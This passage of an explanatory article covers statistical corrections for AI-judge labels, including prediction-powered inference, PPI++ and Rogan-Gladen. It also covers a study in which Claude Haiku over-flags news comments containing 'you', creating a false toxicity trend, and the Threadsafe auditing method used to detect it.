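The human labels alone would have given 22%. The detector flagged a larger share of the 500 answers than of the other 20,000, which suggests that the sample happened to contain a higher proportion of hallucinations than the rest. The method adjusts for this difference.

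It also reduces the uncertainty. Suppose 35 of the detector's 130 flags were false alarms, and it missed 15 hallucinations. The variance formula in Chen, Lu and colleagues' *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a 95% margin of error of 2.8 points, compared with 3.6 for the human labels alone. Reaching 2.8 points without the detector would take about 830 human labels.

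*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) describes poor predictions as merely failing to improve precision. That is too generous to the basic method, which can do worse than human labels alone. A tuned version, PPI++, avoids this by reducing the detector's influence when it adds little information:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (flagged share in the collection − flagged share in the sample)

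Setting λ = 1 gives the basic method, and the estimate in the example is 22% + (24% − 26%) = 20%. With λ = 0, the estimate uses only the human labels.

The table applies Chen and colleagues' formulas to the detector with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. It gives the 95% margin of error, in percentage points, for 1,000 random human labels and an unlimited number of detector labels.

| Method | True rate 1% | True rate 30% |
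|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±0.62 | ±2.84 |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | ±1.60 | ±1.79 |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | ±1.36 | ±1.58 |
| PPI++ with the best λ | ±0.58 | ±1.51 |

When the failure rate is 30%, the detector roughly halves the margin of error. At 1%, its many false alarms add more uncertainty than its correct flags remove, and even PPI++ barely improves on using the human labels alone. A detector for rare failures needs a very low false-positive rate to save much labelling.

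Lee and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the Rogan-Gladen correction. By their formula, a judge that correctly labels 90% of failing outputs and 90% of sound ones beats human labels alone only if the failure rate is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven LLM judges they tested on human preference votes met the formula's condition, although GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark.

Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples. Lee and colleagues still prefer Rogan-Gladen because it remains valid when the failure rate changes but the judge's error rates don't. With fixed error rates, the detector in the table overstates a 1% failure rate by 4.85 points but a 30% rate by 0.5 points, so the overstatement measured on one model shouldn't be subtracted from another model's flagged share.

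That advantage depends on the judge's error rates staying the same, and Fiedler's results show that they may not. Labeling a random sample of each new model's outputs and using PPI++ therefore seems safer, and the labels also let the researcher check the judge's error rates on that model.

Researchers can also choose which outputs to label as results arrive. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) estimated how many headlines in a collection were misinformation. Its method needed 616 human labels for an interval 10 percentage points wide, compared with 742 for the best earlier method. A simple random sample with its size fixed in advance would need about 380. The extra labels allow the researcher to check the interval after every label and stop at any point.

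### A false trend caused by the word "you"

A detector's error rates can also differ between parts of one collection, which can create a false trend. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, studied 1.25 million human-written news comments from the Civil Comments collection. Human raters labeled 7.6% of them toxic. Claude Haiku 5.5, given the same question and definitions, flagged 22%.

Many of the false alarms were comments that addressed someone as "you". Haiku flagged a friendly recommendation to read an article when the comment used "you" but not when it used "they". The table gives the share of non-toxic comments that each labeler flagged. The human rater is one person compared with the majority of the other raters.

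| Labeler | No "you" or related word | Four or more |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12% | 51% |
| One human rater | 6% | 10% |

People use "you" more often in replies. The word or a related form appeared in 23% of non-toxic comments that started a thread and 61% of those six or more replies down. Haiku therefore wrongly flagged more of the deeper comments as toxic. Toxicity rose by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply according to Haiku's labels, but fell by 0.12 points according to the human labels.

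To test whether the word "you" itself caused the false rise, Yue and Vance changed it to "they" or "them" in 24,116 comments and had Haiku relabel the comments. This removed two thirds of the false rise. When they compared only comments with the same number of such words, the false rise disappeared.

The evidence suggests that Haiku was not detecting hostility the raters had missed, even though they had seen each comment without the one it answered. Among comments that no rater had marked as toxic or insulting, Haiku flagged 8% of those without "you" and 43% of those that used the word four or more times. Another group of raters did see the earlier comment, and their labels showed no rise with depth either.

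Three obvious remedies made the false rise larger: showing Haiku the comment being answered, explaining in its instructions that addressing someone isn't toxic in itself, and having it reason at length before answering. All seven language models in the study flagged comments containing "you" too often, but the effect on the trend varied. When Gemma 3 flagged as many comments as the human raters did, its trend was not measurably different from theirs.

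Yue and Vance did not find this bias when they tested Haiku on nearly 79,000 turns from conversations between people and chatbots. The presence of "you" did not raise its false-positive rate, although Haiku flagged turns with three or more such words more often. Most safe turns in these dialogues address the other party. The result for news comments therefore may not hold for model output, but other features of that output could cause the same kind of error.

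### Why the standard correction and kappa both failed

For a trend, the standard correction divides the measured slope by recall minus the false-positive rate. This works if the error rates are the same at every depth, because constant errors only make a trend look weaker. But Haiku's false positives became more common with depth, and the correction magnified their effect, raising the slope from 0.93 to 2.02 points per level.

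In a hypothetical example from Yue and Vance, 10% of comments are toxic at every depth from 0 to 6. A labeler always catches 80% of the toxic comments, but the share of non-toxic comments it wrongly flags rises by one point per level, from 5% at depth 0 to 11% at depth 6. The labeler will therefore report toxicity rising by 0.9 points per level when there is no rise. The correction uses the average false-positive rate of 8%, so it divides 0.9 by 0.72 (80% minus 8%) and gives an even steeper rise of 1.25 points per level.

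This labeler's kappa is 0.58, but even a much higher kappa wouldn't rule out the problem, because kappa is calculated only from the totals in the confusion matrix and doesn't reflect where in a conversation the errors occur. Yue and Vance calculated that a labeler with a kappa of 0.9, flagging as many comments as the raters did, could report any trend from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65. The extremes would require its few errors to occur where they distort the trend most.

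Kappa was still informative in practice. Haiku's kappa was only about 0.25, lower than a single rater's 0.43, which was a reason to be wary of using its labels. No labeler with a kappa of at least 0.6 reversed a trend or found a significant one where the human labels had none. But kappa was a poor guide for choosing among the seven language models. When each flagged as many comments as the raters did, the two Claude models agreed with the raters most but also distorted the trend most.

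### Auditing the trend

Yue and Vance's audit method, Threadsafe, estimates the trend in the human labels directly. It combines the ideas behind prediction-powered inference and weighted sampling:

1. The language model and some cheaper classifiers score every comment.
2. People label a small initial sample.
3. A statistical model uses the scores and each comment's place in the conversation to predict how likely people are to call it toxic.
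4. People label more comments in four rounds, and the statistical model is updated after each. A comment has a higher chance of selection if it affects the trend strongly and its label is hard to predict.
5. The method calculates the trend from the predictions for all comments, then corrects it with the human labels.

Leaving aside the initial sample, the calculation in the last step is

estimate = Σ wᵢqᵢ + Σ wᵢ(Zᵢ − qᵢ)/sᵢ

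Here wᵢ is how much comment i counts towards the trend, qᵢ is its predicted chance of being toxic, Zᵢ is its human label (1 for toxic, 0 for not) and sᵢ is its chance of being selected for labelling. The first sum covers all comments and the second only the labelled ones. If a labelled comment had a 1-in-20 chance of selection, its prediction error counts 20 times, to stand for similar unlabelled comments. Because the chances of selection are known, the second sum corrects for the language model's bias on average, even if that bias is large. A bad model still makes the estimate less precise.

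In simulated audits, Threadsafe's 95% intervals contained the true value 95% of the time, even with only 250 labels. With the same number of labels, the intervals from PPI++, which used a uniform random sample, contained the true value 89% of the time on average and 55% in the worst case. PPI++ performed worst on trends that depended heavily on the few comments in short threads, because a small random sample contains hardly any of those comments.

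About 1,000 human labels were enough to rule out Haiku's rising trend, with a typical margin of 0.54 points per level. With 8,000 labels, the margin narrowed to 0.16, still too wide to distinguish the slight fall in the human labels from no trend.
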